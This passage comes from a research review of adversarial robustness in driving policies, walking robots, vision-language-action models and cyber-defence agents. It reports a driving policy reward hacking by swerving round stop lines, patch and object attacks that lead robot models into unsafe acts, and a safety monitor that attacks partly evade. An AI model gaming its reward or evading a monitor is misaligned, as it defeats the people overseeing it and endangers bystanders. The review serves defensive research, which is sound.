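Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, tried to build a similar system for their own city, but their two policies scored 30 and 29 on the same routes, well below Gigaflow's score. Both networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had trained on a map of Tartu, while Gigaflow had trained on maps derived from CARLA. The policy that scored 29 hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did, but it lost many points for breaking traffic rules and leaving its route.

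In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA penalises this, but their own simulator did not. The rest were the swerves round the stop line described earlier, a case of reward hacking. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations despite what seems to have been a similar reward, and the Tartu team could not explain the difference. Self-play therefore does not always lead to this exploit, but a test that measures only collisions would not detect it.

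The Tartu policies also relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. On the CARLA routes, they became stuck in 17% of scenarios. In some of these, the policy had pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked, and neither made way. In a separate test on Waymo recordings, the team examined 56 failures. In 11% of them, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

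In 64 scenes with a person walking over a crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The reward included nothing for giving way to pedestrians.

Varying the simulated drivers only partly solves this problem, because it gives the policy practice with careless drivers but not with deliberate attacks. The Tartu team gave each driver a different penalty for collisions. Drivers in the lowest tenth of the penalty range appeared in about 19% of possible pairs but 49% of collisions, and the other driver's caution made little difference.

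Other researchers have changed what the policy meets in training. *TerraZero*, from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, criticises Gigaflow for using variants of one synthetic road network and for leaving out construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. It adds these to maps of real streets. *SPACeR* keeps self-play closer to human driving by rewarding actions that a model trained on human drivers considers likely:

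r = r_task + α log π_human(a | s)

Here α sets the weight of human likeness, and π_human is the model's probability for action a in situation s. The method reduced the average distance between simulated and recorded paths from 12.7 metres to 4.1 metres, measured using the closest of several attempts. The simulated traffic should therefore be more familiar, though it can still include dangerous driving because people sometimes drive that way.

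*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, tests directly whether self-play helps. The main policy, DriveRL, trained in traffic that replayed recordings or followed a simple rule for keeping its distance. In the self-play versions, the policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. Self-play gave no consistent advantage. Averaged over six test settings, DriveRL scored 93.01 out of 100, while the best self-play version scored 93.11 and three others scored between 92.2 and 92.4.

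However, the test was poorly suited to finding such an advantage, because the benchmark's other vehicles either replay recordings or follow the same kind of distance-keeping rule that DriveRL had trained with. There is therefore little reward for negotiating with drivers who respond like people. The two versions also trained on different schedules. Xiaomi still chose self-play for its road vehicles because it expected more natural interactions. The comparison did not include hostile drivers, so it does not show which policy would better withstand an attack.

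In another *DriveZero* experiment, adding a penalty for running red lights cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the policy's benchmark score fell in all six settings. The benchmark does not count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at the score would have removed the penalty.

Self-play and altered recordings could work well together. Self-play gives a policy long and varied experience, and a scene generator can alter recordings to search for situations where the policy still fails. Engineers would then need a second generator, or a newly trained adversary, to test the resulting policy.

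### When the car misreads the road

Training against dangerous traffic teaches a policy how to act when it has the positions of the other vehicles. In many of these simulations, the simulator always supplies those positions, along with the vehicles' speeds. Sisask and colleagues call their own assumption of perfect observation a fundamental limitation. On the road, some vehicles are hidden, and others are detected in the wrong place or not at all.

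Suppose a false sign, a sticker or some other deception keeps a car from recognising a stationary vehicle until it is 30 metres away. At 20 metres per second and with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs more than 33 metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it will hit the vehicle at about 6 metres per second. Better braking decisions cannot prevent that collision. To avoid it, the car needs another sensor that detects the vehicle sooner, a lower speed or room to swerve.

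Researchers have begun to use policies trained in simple simulators to train camera-based ones. In *DriveZero*, DriveRL, which is given the positions of other vehicles, teaches a second policy that has only camera images. On an ordinary set of scenes, the teacher scored 95.8 and the camera policy 94.8. On a harder set, the teacher scored 55.6 and the camera policy 51.5, although extra simulated training scenes raised the camera policy's score to 57.1.

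In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by self-play in a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes. They then retrained only the perception part of the network, so that real images would produce the same internal description of a scene as the simple drawings. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the policy completed 50.1% of its routes on average, compared with 54.5% for the best camera policy in *DriveZero*.

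These tests measure how well the system drives from untampered images. In Rowe and colleagues' design, the planning part relies on the perception part's description of the road. If a deceptive image causes the perception part to describe an empty road, the planning part will drive as it learned to on an empty road.

Xiaomi included recorded errors from its own perception system in the training of its road vehicles' policy. This is sensible preparation for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can search for the error that does the most damage. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' learned adversary found pushes that random testing missed.

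A claim about deception also has to be tested on the complete production vehicle, which may compare several sensors, follow objects from one image to the next or check signs against a stored map. An attack that fools an image-recognition network in a laboratory may fail against such a car, or succeed because the safeguards share the same weakness. Testers should report whether the car's behaviour changed, because a misread sign matters less if the car still drives safely.

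### People who obstruct cars, and roads that close

The man in Denver who boxed in driverless taxis with cones wanted them to stop, and he could do that without deceiving a camera or causing a crash. Training against collisions encourages stopping. The timid policy in Nie and colleagues' study, which completed half its route, would be easy to block this way. The Tartu policies sometimes got stuck even when nobody was trying to block them.

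A developer could include obstruction in training by counting a long unnecessary stop as a failure. The reward would need careful design, or the policy might learn to push past pedestrians or drive over equipment. People can also provide some of the remedy outside the policy, since remote staff can guide a trapped car and an operator can send help to a passenger. The relevant measurements are then how often cars get stuck, how long it takes to free them and whether anyone is in danger meanwhile.

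Unexpected conditions can make a driverless car fail even without an attacker. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

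Nobody in that incident was trying to make the cars fail. The cars had to recognise that a road had closed and that the patrol cars had authority over the traffic behind them. The scene generators described above are unlikely to produce this situation, because they look for vehicle paths that end in collisions. To a policy that receives only each vehicle's size, position and speed, a line of patrol cars holding back traffic looks like slow cars to overtake. Waymo's cars may have failed for a different reason, so the incident is not evidence against any particular training method.

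The Denver and freeway cases also call for opposite responses to cones. A car that treats every cone as a barrier is easier to trap, but making it more willing to drive past cones also makes it more likely to enter a closed road. To do well in both cases, the car has to work out who placed the cones and why, or ask a person who can, and practice at avoiding collisions teaches it little about that.

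### What companies disclose

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* gives an unusually clear account of reinforcement learning in cars on public roads. It reports that Xiaomi has put a policy called DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles. Xiaomi trained DriveRL through self-play with extensive domain randomisation, and used its driving records only to set up scenes and destinations. On the road, separate onboard systems give DriveRL data on nearby vehicles, a local map and a route. Most of the paper's headline results come from a different, camera-only policy.

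Xiaomi released a video of DriveRL driving a car on a crowded urban road. In its description of the deployment, Xiaomi doesn't report the distance driven, the number of crashes or how often a person had to take over, and it doesn't describe any test with a hostile driver or deceptive sensor readings. The account shows that a policy trained by self-play can control a real car in dense traffic, but it doesn't include enough information to judge how safely.

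The link to deployed vehicles is less clear in other companies' publications. PlusAI describes a learned policy with a separate safety layer for its trucks. Applied Intuition's *TerraZero* and *SPACeR* report benchmark results, which do not show that any customer's vehicle uses a policy trained this way. Rowe and colleagues include employees of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, but their paper also reports results in simulation and on recorded data.

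Waymo's name appears throughout this research because many groups use its dataset. The policies they train on Waymo recordings are not the company's own, so their crash rates don't measure the safety of Waymo's cars. To support a claim of adversarial robustness, a company would have to disclose whether the policy in its vehicles was trained against an adversary and what that adversary could do. It would also have to test the software its vehicles run against new adversaries and publish the results.

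## Robots: withstanding pushes, sensor errors and deliberate interference

Unlike a car, a walking robot has to keep its balance at every step. Researchers can let it fall in a laboratory without endangering anyone, so they have tried some attacks on real robots as well as in simulation. In 2024, Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich carried out almost the whole test procedure. They found attacks in simulation, repeated one on a real robot, retrained the policy and attacked it again.

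### The ETH Zurich experiments

The researchers attacked two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained the simpler one themselves as a teaching example. It receives the robot's speed, tilt and joint positions, but no information about the ground. The other also receives the height of the ground around the robot and keeps a memory of recent movements. This second policy seldom fails in ordinary use, and a robotics team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition held in real underground environments.

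In the push tests described earlier, only the learned adversary made the robot fall. Those tests simulated the robot walking across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, using the simpler policy. The four standard tests were a constant push, a push that changed at random every two seconds, a full-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, and a knock lasting 0.2 seconds.

The adversary had an advantage partly because it could change its push at every control step. In a later test, Shi and colleagues limited an adversary to five changes a second and withheld the robot's joint readings from it, though they also let it alter the robot's sideways and turning commands. It still brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds on average. A learned adversary can time a push for a moment when the robot's weight is badly placed, then push again as the robot tries to recover, a sequence that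 random pushes seldom produce.

### Why lowering the reward did not cause falls

The robot stayed on its feet when Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the robot's reward. Walking rewards mostly measure how closely the robot follows its speed command, with deductions for faults such as excessive motor force. A fall ends the run, so the robot can neither earn nor lose any more reward, while a robot that stumbles along can go on losing it.

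Suppose a stumbling robot loses 0.2 reward at every step. An adversary that keeps it stumbling for another 200 steps gains 40 (ignoring the discount), whereas one that knocks it over gains nothing further. The adversary therefore learns to make the robot walk badly without letting it fall.

The researchers replaced this with a reward for causing falls. At each step, the adversary received

r = −U + 0.1 × tilt + 0.05 × shaking + 5 × overload

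where U is 1 while the robot has not failed and 0 otherwise. Tilt runs from −1 when the robot is standing to 1 when it is lying down. Shaking is the sum of its squared rates of roll and pitch, and overload measures how far the motors exceed their force limits.

The penalty of 1 per step encourages the adversary to end the run quickly, and the attack failed without it. The other terms reward progress towards a fall, which helps the adversary learn before it has caused one. Training settled after 240 iterations with all the terms, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the overload term. The robot still fell in both cases where terms were removed.

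With other weights, one adversary made the robot's body strike its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor. A developer who wants to rule out several kinds of damage therefore needs to train an adversary for each.

### A fall at three degrees

The competition policy was harder to defeat. Shi and colleagues allowed three kinds of interference: misleading speed and turning commands, errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and small forces on its feet. Within the limits they set, no single kind made the robot fall, but any two together could.

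The researchers could not reproduce the forces accurately on the real machine, so the hardware test combined hostile commands with orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where they stopped the run just before the robot hit the ground. With the errors scaled down to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. This is evidence that an attack found in simulation can expose a real weakness.

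The 3-degree figure is not a general safety limit, however. The robot withstood errors of that size when it was not also receiving hostile commands. The 2-degree test reused the existing attack at a smaller scale, so an adversary trained for that limit might have succeeded. The hardware tests took place on flat ground, whereas in simulation an adversary with information about the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs before making it fall.

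The attack is a more realistic model of natural errors than of sabotage. The 3-degree limit was close to the errors measured indoors, which tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The researchers also kept the attack smooth, because without that restriction it switched abruptly between extremes. A saboteur would need access to the robot's software and a constant supply of its sensor readings, and with that much access could probably send bad commands directly to the motors.

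Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. In simulation, the same method made another four-legged robot fall while a conventional program controlled it by calculating its movements from a physical model.

### Retraining and attacking again

Shi and colleagues continued training the competition policy in simulation to repair it. Each run had a 5% chance of using the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because frequent attacks can make a robot overcautious. They then trained new adversaries, allowing orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The new adversaries failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator pushed the robot at the same time.

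Retraining had little effect on ordinary walking. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second. The researchers also tested the real robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance with the original policy but recovered with the retrained one.

This outcome is much better than that of the Go defences. Physical limits may explain part of the difference, since an attacker cannot turn a 5-degree error into an arbitrary one, but the search for new attacks was also less thorough. The researchers found that each training run tends to settle on one method of attack, and they do not guarantee that their adversaries cover every weakness. By comparison, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per policy.

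Another of their experiments shows why one round of retraining may not be enough. They trained the simpler policy with random pushes, mostly from the front or back. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. A developer who had repeated only the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the robot was fixed. It coped well with pushes to both sides only after another round of training.

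### What 100 volunteers could find

Engineers often test robots by pushing them. To find out how well people do this, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simpler policy in simulation. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes with a joystick and could push the robot with up to 100 newtons in each direction while altering its sideways and turning commands.

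Three of the testers made the robot fall. Their successful attacks averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for the learned adversary, which also caused more violent falls. If 3% of such testers typically succeed, a company that relied on ten of them would have a 74% chance of finding no failure.

The result is a reason not to rely on short manual tests, but it provides little evidence of what a determined human attacker could do. The adversary had been trained in simulation before the comparison, while each volunteer had only five minutes. People might do much better after weeks of practice, or by copying an attack that a program had already found, as Go players did with the cyclic attack.

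### Adversarial training on two legs

Two-legged robots have less support than four-legged ones, so small errors matter more. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. Their adversary could alter the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its chosen movements and the strength of its motors.

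It also had to decide when to attack, because each attack carried a charge:

adversary's score = instability caused − λ × number of steps attacked

With a suitable λ, the adversary attacked when the robot was about to climb stairs but not when it was on flat ground. This selectivity helped to limit over-caution. In simulation, policies trained under strong constant attacks did worse in undisturbed walking than policies trained with domain randomisation, while those trained against the selective adversary lost less performance. If λ was too high, the adversary attacked so rarely that the robot learned little from it.

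The researchers used the same types and sizes of disturbance for randomisation as for the adversary, which makes the comparison fairer. In simulation, the policies trained with randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and 0% under learned attacks. The adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under learned attacks. Those learned attacks were the kind used in training, so a different adversary might be more successful.

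They then compared the two types of policy on a real G1, with 20 attempts on each terrain.

| Terrain | Success after randomisation | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The policy trained adversarially succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the policy trained with randomisation. The latter often tripped on thin ridges where sections of the course joined, which the robot's map of the ground tended to miss. In a separate test, where the robot had to imitate a 48-second dance, it lost its balance after 26 seconds with randomisation but completed the dance with adversarial training.

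These are some of the best hardware results supporting Pinto and colleagues' hypothesis that resisting an adversary also helps with ordinary surprises. The learned attacks ran only in simulation, so the results don't show that the real robot can resist an attacker. Adversarial training also started from a policy that could already walk, so longer training may account for some of the improvement.

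*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller benefit on TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall. Its knee and ankle motors work through connected linkages, which many simulators replace with simpler independent joints. The researchers trained one policy with the simplified joints, one with an accurate model of the linkages, and one with that model plus an adversary.

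They tested all three in simulation by applying steady forces of up to 30 newtons along each horizontal axis for ten seconds. On average, the robot stayed up for 4.77 seconds with the simplified model, 8.48 with the accurate model, and 9.71 with both the accurate model and the adversary. Correcting the model added about three times as much time upright as adding the adversary did, although the ten-second limit left little room for further improvement.

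Adversarial training made a larger difference when the commands were erratic. In the most severe test, the robot completed 73 of 100 simulated runs with adversarial training and 12 without it. This test resembled the training, in which the adversary could alter the robot's speed commands. Adversarial training also reduced errors in five of six ordinary walking and turning tasks, but slightly increased them when the robot walked backwards. TopA has also walked on real ground, but all these comparisons come from the simulator.

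### Robustness without an adversary

Some robots cope well with disturbances without adversarial training. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid, the Booster T1, with randomised physics, delays, pushes and kicks. The physical robot regained a stable gait within a few steps after a 10-kilogram ball struck it. It also walked on grass, stone paths and a 10-degree slope. These demonstrations show that randomisation can work, but without a count of successes and failures, they do not show how reliably.

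Another approach is to estimate a disturbance as it happens and correct for it. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added such an estimator to a four-legged robot, the DeepRobotics Lite3. The estimator compares the robot's motion with what a simple physical model predicts from the motor forces, and treats the difference as a disturbance. The controller adjusts the motors to cancel that disturbance, and the policy receives the estimate as an extra input.

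With the estimator, the real robot carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own mass, although the training simulator had added at most 3 kilograms to its weight. A standard learned policy managed 7.5 kilograms. The robot with the estimator also stepped down 16 centimetres in all five attempts, while the standard policy failed every attempt at 10 centimetres or more. Across five outdoor terrains, the robot succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts with the estimator and 5 of 25 without it. Five attempts per terrain are too few for a precise success rate, but the difference is large.

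Estimation works best when disturbances change slowly. In Han and colleagues' design, the estimate d̂ follows the true disturbance d according to

rate of change of d̂ = L(d − d̂)

At the chosen setting of L = 1, the estimate covers about 63% of a constant disturbance after one second. That is fast enough for a heavy load, which stays on the robot's back, but a person can reverse a push in much less than a second. The remaining error can be as large as the disturbance's fastest rate of change divided by L.

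In simulation, after a sideways force of 80 newtons lasting 0.48 seconds, the full system returned to normal walking in 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.20 seconds for the standard policy. The researchers attribute the quick recovery to the policy and the compensation working together, rather than to the speed of the estimator. They did not train an adversary to time its pushes against the system.

An estimator also depends on the robot's sensors. When the researchers calculated the disturbance directly from reconstructed accelerations, errors in those values made the real robot fall almost immediately. Their final design is less sensitive to noise, but an attacker who can falsify joint readings could still corrupt both the correction and the policy's ordinary inputs.

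None of these teams compared adversarial training with disturbance estimation on the same robot. A reasonable order is to correct the simulator first, then add randomisation and estimation for loads and terrain, and then use an adversary to look for the remaining failures.

### Robots that follow instructions

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models to carry out tasks. These large neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", into movements. Developers often train them to imitate recorded demonstrations instead of using trial and error. A model trained this way has not practised against an adversary, and the results for walking policies do not carry over to it.

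Attackers can interfere with such a model without touching the robot. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed pattern where a real robot arm's camera could see it. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts per task in each condition. The attacker needed some access to the model and a recording of the start of the task, but could not alter the software or the instruction.

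Some of that drop may have come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar object. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, checked for this in simulation by adding a harmless picture, which raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. Attack pictures raised it to at least 79.3%. The researchers designed some of the attack pictures using only the model's outputs, so keeping a model's internal details secret is not enough protection. The attack pictures also looked natural, which would make them harder for staff to notice.

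The object can also be three-dimensional. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small patterned ball cut the average success of two models by 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks. In cluttered scenes with changing light, success fell to about 2%.

A failed task is often harmless, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked specifically for dangerous behaviour. They added one ordinary object to a simulated scene, moved it in response to the robot's behaviour and repeated this up to ten times. It was still possible to complete the task safely, but across six models, between 64.9% and 95.5% of runs ended in the unsafe act the researchers were trying to provoke, such as hitting an obstacle or picking up a dangerous item.

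Most of these acts happened while the robot was completing the task or at least handling the right objects, and only a small share came from a general breakdown of its behaviour. More capable models also tended to be less safe in these scenes. One improved model succeeded in 97.1% of normal scenes, up from 76.5% for its predecessor, but its rate of unsafe acts rose from 64.9% to 90.5%. In a small test on real robot arms, with ten attempts per task, more than 80% of attempts led to an unsafe act. In some, the robot grasped a knife that the researchers had placed on the object it was meant to pick up.

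### How well defences work

Compressing or blurring the camera image gave almost no protection against the printed patterns in Wang and colleagues' simulations. On average, 81.0% of runs failed without a defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring. Some of these runs would have failed even without the patterns.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with a monitor, a small network trained to recognise danger from the vision-language-action model's internal signals and halt the robot before it acts unsafely. On tasks similar to those in its training, the monitor cut unsafe acts from 90.9% to 31.4%, while success in normal scenes fell by about 4 percentage points. On two new tasks, unsafe acts fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and success in normal scenes fell by 10 points.

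This is a substantial improvement, but nearly half of the attacks on new tasks still worked. The monitor had also been trained on examples from the same attack method. A stronger test would use an adaptive adversary that looks for scenes where the monitor fails to react.

### Why a stable gait is not enough

A robot might use a vision-language-action model to decide where to walk and what to pick up, and a separate walking policy to move its legs. The walking policy is rewarded for following commands and staying upright, so it has no means of judging whether a command is sensible. If a misleading image makes the robot choose the wrong doorway, improving the walking policy only makes the robot more likely to get through that doorway.

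Suppose that attacks on such a robot make it fall in 10% of tasks, and that it pursues a harmful goal in 30% of the tasks in which it stays up. The share of tasks that go wrong in either way is 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 37%. If adversarial training cuts falls to 1%, a test that counts only falls will show a tenfold improvement, but the combined share drops only to 1% + 0.99 × 30%, or 30.7%. The robot is safer overall, but the share of tasks in which it pursues a harmful goal rises from 27% to 29.7% because it stays up more often.

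If the model has been misled into choosing the wrong goal, protection has to come from elsewhere. Whatever the goal, a runtime filter can keep the robot out of certain areas, limit its speed near people or cap its grip force. Staff can also control what enters the robot's workspace. Good balance still helps, because a walking robot cannot safely cut power to its legs mid-step. It has to reach a stable position first, possibly while someone is pushing it.

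### Trials in hostile settings

The Subterranean Challenge was a demanding field test of walking, but its main difficulties were terrain and the underground environment. The policy used in the competition performed well there, yet a combination of hostile commands and 3-degree errors could make it fall. Success on difficult ground is therefore weak evidence that a policy can withstand deliberate attacks.

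None of the studies above tested robots in the field against people who were jamming their communications or trying to knock them over, so none isolates the effect of adversarial training under those conditions. Shi and colleagues came closest by attacking the same real robot before and after retraining, but they controlled both the attack and the surroundings. In their G1 trials, Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on real terrain, but nobody interfered with the robot.

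A successful mission under jamming would not by itself be evidence that adversarial training works. A drone or ground robot might succeed because it has a better radio, can navigate without GPS or has a sensible rule for what to do when it loses contact. A walking policy that runs on the robot's own computer may need the radio link only to receive commands.

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers would need robots with identical hardware and safeguards, half running an adversarially trained policy and half running one given the same amount of ordinary training. The attackers should not know which policy each robot is running, and should have time to practise and freedom to change tactics between sessions. The researchers would have to count failed missions and people put at risk as well as falls, because a robot that stands still whenever it detects interference will seldom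 fall but may leave an injured person waiting for help.

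## Cyber defence: training against attackers that adapt

A network defender is a policy that reads security alerts from a computer network and chooses a response. Its task is to deal with attackers, whereas a car or a robot may never meet one. It can keep monitoring, examine a suspicious computer, remove malicious processes, restore the computer from a clean copy or block traffic between parts of the network. It can also set up a decoy, a fake service with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder.

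The alerts are noisy, because ordinary work sets some off and intruders often set off none. Most responses also disrupt legitimate users. Suppose that restoring a computer costs 10 in lost work, that leaving an intruder on it costs 200, and that p is the chance that an alert is genuine. Restoring is then the better choice when

200p > 10

or when p is above 5%. The defender has to estimate p from experience, and the attacker's behaviour affects it.

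### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Researchers train these policies in simulators. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, as the most prominent one. The CAGE challenges, a series of competitions from the Technical Cooperation Program, are based on CybORG. The program is a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

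In CAGE 4, five defender agents each protect part of a simulated military network. Each agent receives alerts only from its own part and can send the others one byte per step. Simulated staff use the network throughout, and occasionally one of them lets the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The team loses points when staff cannot work, whether the attacker or the defenders caused the disruption, so a perfect score is zero.

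A short intrusion might go like this:

1. An employee opens a phishing message, which gives the attacker ordinary user access to an office workstation.
2. The attacker looks for other computers. The defender receives an alert about unusual connections, which might be harmless.
3. The defender examines the workstation. While it does so, the attacker gains administrator control.
4. The defender finds a malicious process. Erasing it might have been enough earlier, but an intruder with administrator control could have hidden other ways back in, so the defender restores the whole workstation. Its user cannot work until that finishes, and the team loses points.
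5. The defender uses its one-byte message to report an administrator-level intrusion. The agent protecting the servers sets up a decoy and watches for connections from the office.

Blocking all traffic from the office at step 2 would have contained the attacker sooner, but it would also have cut off everyone else there, possibly because of a false alarm.

### Why one scripted attacker is not enough

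The default attacker in CAGE 4 is a script. According to *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), the script assigns each computer it has found to one of nine states, such as "known" or "under administrator control", and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities for that state. By default, 75% of its choices target servers.

A policy trained against this script can come to depend on how the script behaves. Suppose the scripted attacker always scans loudly, so only 1% of quiet alerts are genuine. Ignoring a quiet alert then carries an average penalty of 2, while restoring carries a penalty of 10, so the policy learns to ignore quiet alerts. If a new attacker scans quietly and 30% of quiet alerts become genuine, the average penalty for ignoring one rises to 60, but the policy still ignores them.

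*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of overfitting in a much simpler game, where an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server. At each of 100 steps, a player can do nothing, check who controls the resource, or take it. Checking subtracts 1 from the player's score, taking the resource subtracts 2, and holding it adds 1 per step. A player only finds out that the other has taken the resource by checking or trying to take it back.

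One defender was trained against five scripted attackers in sequence. It scored 21.9 against one of them, a script that struck every four steps, but −10.4 when the same script struck every six steps.

Their alternative, a version of the PSRO population method described earlier, trained the defender against a mixture of all five scripts. In two variants, the scripts that gave the defender the most trouble appeared more often. These variants counted a game as won if the defender held the resource for at least 50% or 70% of the time.

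| How the defender trained | Average, five training scripts | Strikes every 4 steps (training) | Strikes every 6 steps (new) | Average, seven new variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script after another | 23.2 | 21.9 | −10.4 | 14.2 |
| Equal mixture | 25.8 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 27.2 |
| Harder scripts more often, 50% target | 31.1 | 36.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Harder scripts more often, 70% target | 27.4 | 43.5 | 4.2 | 20.1 |

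Training against a mixture helped but did not remove overfitting. The defender with the 70% target scored best of the four against the four-step script, but lost most of that score when the timing changed. The new variants were only the old scripts with different settings, and Cadet and colleagues did not train a new attacker against any finished defender.

They also tried adding earlier versions of the defender to the pool of opponents, in a setting where the penalty for checking was only 0.1. Scores against scripted opponents fell, and two trained players reached a stalemate in which each kept checking and taking the resource back.

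### Games between trained attackers and defenders

The double-oracle method trains both the attacker and the defender, and adds each new policy to a pool. *CyGym* applies it to a network of ten devices over 30 steps, in a scenario modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The attacker starts with control of part of the network. The defender earns reward for completed work, and loses it for defensive actions and for each device the attacker controls.

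The payoffs below are for a trained attacker from the final pool. The fixed routine scans the network every 7 days and resets it every 30.

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Double-oracle defender | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Fixed routine | −442.2 | 840 |

The double-oracle defender had the best payoff of the three, but the attacker did slightly better against it than against no defence. The fixed routine held the attacker back much more but greatly reduced the defender's payoff. Further experiments in *CyGym* help to explain this. The defender scanned less as work became more valuable or as defending carried a larger penalty, and in extreme cases it stopped defending. A policy can therefore be close to optimal for its reward and still provide little security.

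A second version of the game cut the value of work to a hundredth of what it had been and gave the attacker one exploit (a method of breaking in) that the defender did not know about. In this version, the trained defence reduced the attacker's payoff from 954 to 612.

The choice of test attacker also matters, because an attacker trained against one defender may not be the most dangerous opponent for another. Against the fixed routine, an attacker that acted at random earned 1,044, while the trained attacker, which had learned to beat the trained defender, earned 840.

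Ten devices is a very small network. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extended the method to 10,000 devices with a system called MetaDOAR. At each step, a small neural network scores every device and passes a shortlist to the main policy, which can act only on the shortlisted devices. The shortlist grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it has one device in a network of 10 and four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores recent value estimates to avoid recalculating them. Memory use stayed at about 1.4 gigabytes, and payoff construction time stayed at 1 to 2 milliseconds.

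With 1,000 devices, the average payoff per device was 0.140, compared with 0.070 for the original *CyGym* method. With 10,000, it was 0.010, compared with 0.006. These figures come from only two training runs per setting. They also average the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so a stronger attacker could raise them as easily as a stronger defender could. They are evidence that the computation scales, but not that large networks became safer.

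The shortlist has a price, since the best response may involve a device that is not on it. Lanier and Vorobeychik proved that, under idealised assumptions, the total loss is at most

Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the most that a shortlist can cost at any single decision. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100Δ, so even a small loss at each decision could add up to a large one.

### How close to equilibrium, and at what cost

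The aim of these games is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. The usual measure of distance from it is exploitability:

ε = the larger of the two players' best possible gains from switching

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 means neither side could gain more than 2% of the range by changing strategy. Cadet and colleagues and *CyGym* compare payoffs without measuring ε. MetaDOAR's average payoff settled after about three rounds in a 1,000-device test, but this does not show how close the strategies were to an equilibrium.

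Measuring ε is expensive because every pairing of an attacker with a defender needs many simulator runs, and 21 policies on each side make 441 pairings. In September 2026, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, proposed simulating only the pairings likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with a learned model. They also proved that errors in the predictions cannot affect either player's ε once the simulator has covered

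n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

pairings, where n is the number of policies on each side and s is the number that the equilibrium uses. With 21 policies a side, that is 80 pairings if each player uses two of them and 360 if each uses twelve. The saving therefore depends on how many tactics the players need to mix.

They measured ε accurately in artificial games, where they could calculate every payoff.

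| Game | Method | Simulator runs | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial game | Selected pairings | 256 | 0.024 |
| Simple artificial game | Every pairing | 784 | 0.036 |
| Military resource allocation | Selected pairings | 256 | 0.082 |
| Military resource allocation | Every pairing | 784 | 0.045 |

In the simple game, the selective method did as well as simulating everything, with about a third of the computation. Its apparent lead could be due to chance. In the resource-allocation game, where the equilibrium uses many more strategies, the method also saved computation but produced a less stable solution.

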